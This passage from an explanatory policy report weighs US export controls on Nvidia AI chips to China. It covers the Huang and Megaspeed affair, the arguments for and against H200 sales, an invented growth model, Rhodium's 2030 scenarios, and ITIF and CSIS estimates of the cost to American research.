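The halt came during a political crisis over smuggled chips. On 12 November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over personal conduct that included a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation. The Commerce Department filed its rule on remote access four days later. On 23 November the board reinstated Huang, and the department moved to blacklist Megaspeed. AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) reports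 that the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration once Democrats take control of Congress in January.

Some lawmakers want to pass the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop buyers from redirecting legally exported chips to China (China Money Network, *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention*, 2026). After 11 hours of questioning in Congress, Nvidia's Jensen Huang conceded that some of the company's chips had ended up in China (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026). At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). In his written testimony, Huang denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips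 to any customer it believed was diverting them.

### The argument for selling

Huang argues that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The argument relies on the market-size effect and on the cost of switching software:

1. Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia's chips buy fewer from Huawei, which then has less reason to do research.
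2. Chinese developers keep writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The more they write, the more it costs them to move to Huawei's chips.
3. Huawei gets fewer users to find faults in its chips and software, while the United States keeps a supply that it could threaten to cut off.

In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang adds that Americans should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Selling China an older chip such as the H200 is compatible with both conditions. Kessler defended the January rule on similar grounds, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

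Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, would sell China finished chips but tighten the controls on chipmaking equipment. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, an issue brief from the International Center for Law and Economics, discusses this proposal. In the small model of innovation, the proposal would slow Chinese chipmakers both by exposing them to competition from Nvidia and by depriving them of tools. Thompson also argues that China would have more to lose from a war over Taiwan if it could buy from TSMC. The best trade policy in the Ma–Wang–Zhu model goes further and subsidises electronics exports to China.

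### The reply

An H200 adds to Chinese computing power as soon as a data centre installs it, while any slowdown at Huawei takes years. It also comes with high-bandwidth memory, which China is short of. ICLE quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the company's problem was never money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips". Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

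Opponents also doubt that sales would take much business from Huawei, since Beijing can protect its chipmakers whatever Washington does. The import approvals of August 2026 are good evidence for this. If Beijing allows imports only of chips that domestic companies cannot supply, Nvidia fills a shortage and Huawei loses no customers. Huawei admitted in September that it could not meet demand for its AI chips, so it probably lost few sales to the H200 that autumn.

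In the longer run, Huawei might invest less if it expected Nvidia to supply China freely for a decade, even while its current chips sold out. But it has little reason to expect this. Washington stopped and restarted H20 sales within three months, and Nvidia stopped H200 shipments soon after they began. The state-backed newspaper *Global Times* responded to Huang's return by warning readers not to expect looser restrictions and urging more self-reliance. Brief, uncertain periods of sales may be the worst choice for the United States, since they give Chinese developers more computing power while leaving the country's chipmakers with nearly the same reason to innovate.

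The software argument is stronger, because developers who have Nvidia chips will probably keep using CUDA. But this argument is weakening as new Chinese software makes switching easier.

### When does advanced AI arrive?

ICLE's early 2025 brief explains why the two camps can accept the same facts and still disagree. If AI with large military and economic effects arrives within two or three years, denying China chips limits how much of that AI China can run during the critical period. If such AI takes ten years or more, China will probably have built its own chip industry by then. In that case, the controls would have cost American companies revenue and given China a reason to build faster.

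An invented example shows how timing interacts with the strength of the innovation response. Suppose China makes 1 unit of computing in year 0. Its domestic output then grows by 60 per cent a year if the United States denies it chips, and by 40 per cent a year if the United States sells them, but sales also add 2 units of imported computing every year.

| Year | New computing, denial | New computing, sales | Total so far, denial | Total so far, sales |
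|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 15.1 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 15.8 | 20.9 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 26.3 | 28.3 |
| 6 | 16.8 | 9.5 | 43.1 | 37.9 |

From year 4 onwards, China adds more computing each year under denial than with sales, and from year 6 its total is also larger. The total is the better measure of what China can use, as long as old chips keep working. If advanced AI arrives in year 3, China will have 63 per cent more computing in total with sales than under denial. If it arrives in year 10, China will be adding about three and a half times as much computing a year under denial as with sales.

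The next table keeps growth under denial at 60 per cent and changes how far sales slow it.

| Domestic growth with sales | Denial gives more new computing from | Denial gives more total computing from |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Year 4 | Year 5 |
| 40% | Year 4 | Year 6 |
| 50% | Year 5 | Year 7 |
| 55% | Year 6 | Year 8 |
| 58% | Year 7 | Year 10 |
| 60% | Never | Never |

If domestic growth is the same either way, selling chips only adds to China's computing. But if denial makes domestic growth even 5 percentage points faster, the extra domestic output eventually exceeds the lost imports, because growth compounds. This depends on imports staying at 2 units. If they also grew by 40 per cent a year, as they might if Washington kept licensing newer chips, denial would not give China more new computing until year 9, or a larger total until year 11.

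The original gap of 20 points is also a strong assumption. If output growth in the small model is proportional to innovation, and diffusion plays no part, competition from Nvidia would have to cut the rewards for Chinese innovation by a third to produce it. A cut that large is hard to achieve while Beijing decides how many chips to let in.

### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

The research firm Rhodium Group estimated how two American policies would affect the gap in computing power. Its *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published on 2 December, links the choice between them to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. AI companies already use their models for parts of this work, and Rhodium thinks models that can build their successors without human help may be close. The next few years matter most if such models would give the leader a decisive advantage, but the speed of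 China's own chip development matters more if their effects build up slowly.

In the transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent computing power from large American cloud providers. In the enforcement scenario, Washington blocks remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States has than Chinese companies can use.

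| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, weak growth in Chinese chip output | 2030, strong growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Under enforcement, the American lead in 2030 depends mostly on how quickly China expands its own production. For the same growth in Chinese output, enforcement always leaves China further behind than the transactional policy does. Advocates of selling would object that enforcement encourages that growth. But even if Chinese output grew strongly under enforcement and weakly under the transactional policy, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold in both cases.

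Even on assumptions that favour sales, selling chips would only match enforcement by 2030, and the American lead would be smaller in 2027. After 2030 sales could become the better option for the United States, because enforcement would leave China with a stronger chip industry. China would also own more of its computing under enforcement, whereas Washington could cut off computing that Chinese companies rented from American providers. The scenarios cannot isolate the effect of the H200 because they also differ on smuggling and remote access. Rhodium expects a muddled policy somewhere between the two.

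### What lost sales cost American research

The technology gap also depends on American research, which sales to China help pay for. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year if the United States stopped all chip sales to China, based on their 50.7 per cent share of China's $151 billion chip market in 2024. The report also considers three partial cutoffs.

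| Loss of Chinese revenue | US sales lost | US research lost | US chip industry jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Entity List) | $7.7 billion | About $1 billion | Over 8,000 |
| 25% | $19.2 billion | About $3 billion | About 20,000 |
| 50% | $38.4 billion | About $7 billion | Over 40,000 |
| 100% | $76.7 billion | About $14 billion | Over 80,000 |

Each industry job supports another 5.7 elsewhere in the American economy, according to the industry figures ITIF uses, so a full break would also eliminate almost 500,000 jobs outside the industry. After five years, American companies would have 38 per cent of the world market instead of 48 per cent, and would spend $15 billion less a year on research than without the break.

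ITIF calculated these figures by assuming that companies always spend 17.7 per cent of revenue on research, so every $100 of lost sales cuts research spending by $17.70. ITIF calls this assumption conservative because companies usually reduce the share of revenue they spend on research when revenue falls. But ITIF also assumes that American companies find no other buyers for the chips, which exaggerates the loss when chips are scarce.

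ITIF divides the lost sales among foreign companies according to their existing market shares, and assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule to block those companies' sales. South Korean companies gain the most, about $21 billion. Chinese companies gain only $9 billion, but that would raise their revenue by about a third, enough for a noticeable market-size effect. The model does not estimate what Chinese companies would achieve with the extra revenue.

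Studies of actual controls have found mixed results. An analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York covered American export controls in all industries since 1997. It found that affected American suppliers had lower stock returns than market movements would predict, and that their bank borrowing, profits and employment fell. Such financial harm could reduce research later, but these outcomes are not measures of innovation.

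CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked at innovation more directly and found no substantial evidence of harm. It covers the 30 American and allied companies in a leading index of chip stocks. Its author, Andreas Schumacher, used the companies' investor calls to decide which of them the controls had affected, then compared the two years before each control with the two years after.

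| Control | Measure | Affected companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, May 2019 | Research spending | About +30% | About +30% |
| Huawei listing, May 2019 | Patent filings | +21% | +12% |
| October 2022 controls | Research spending | +68% | +27% |

The controls can hardly have caused the extra growth in research after 2022. The companies they affected sold chips and equipment for AI data centres, and demand for those products was rising fast. Without the controls, research at these companies might have grown by 75 per cent, and the comparison could not have detected the difference. The sample is also biased towards successful companies, because it includes only those that were in the index in September 2024.

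The three results are therefore compatible. ITIF calculates the effect of a complete break that has not happened, while CSIS examined narrow controls during an exceptional boom. The New York Fed's sample includes industries where suppliers cannot easily replace lost Chinese customers, but AI chip companies could replace theirs. Nvidia's total revenue was 69 per cent higher than a year earlier even in the quarter when it wrote off $4.5 billion of H20 costs. American equipment makers also replaced lost Chinese business within a few quarters, according to SemiAnalysis, which ICLE quotes. The harm to research may become visible only when the boom slows and other buyers no longer absorb the chips that China would have bought.

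Many of those making these arguments have a financial interest in the answer. Nvidia earns money from sales to China, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that would use the chips. ITIF's figures on research and jobs come from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies. The CSIS study relies partly on what executives tell investors, and executives have reason to reassure investors. Trump owned between $11 million and $55 million of Nvidia stock, according to a Reuters review that China Money Network cites, though the White House says outside institutions manage the investments independently.
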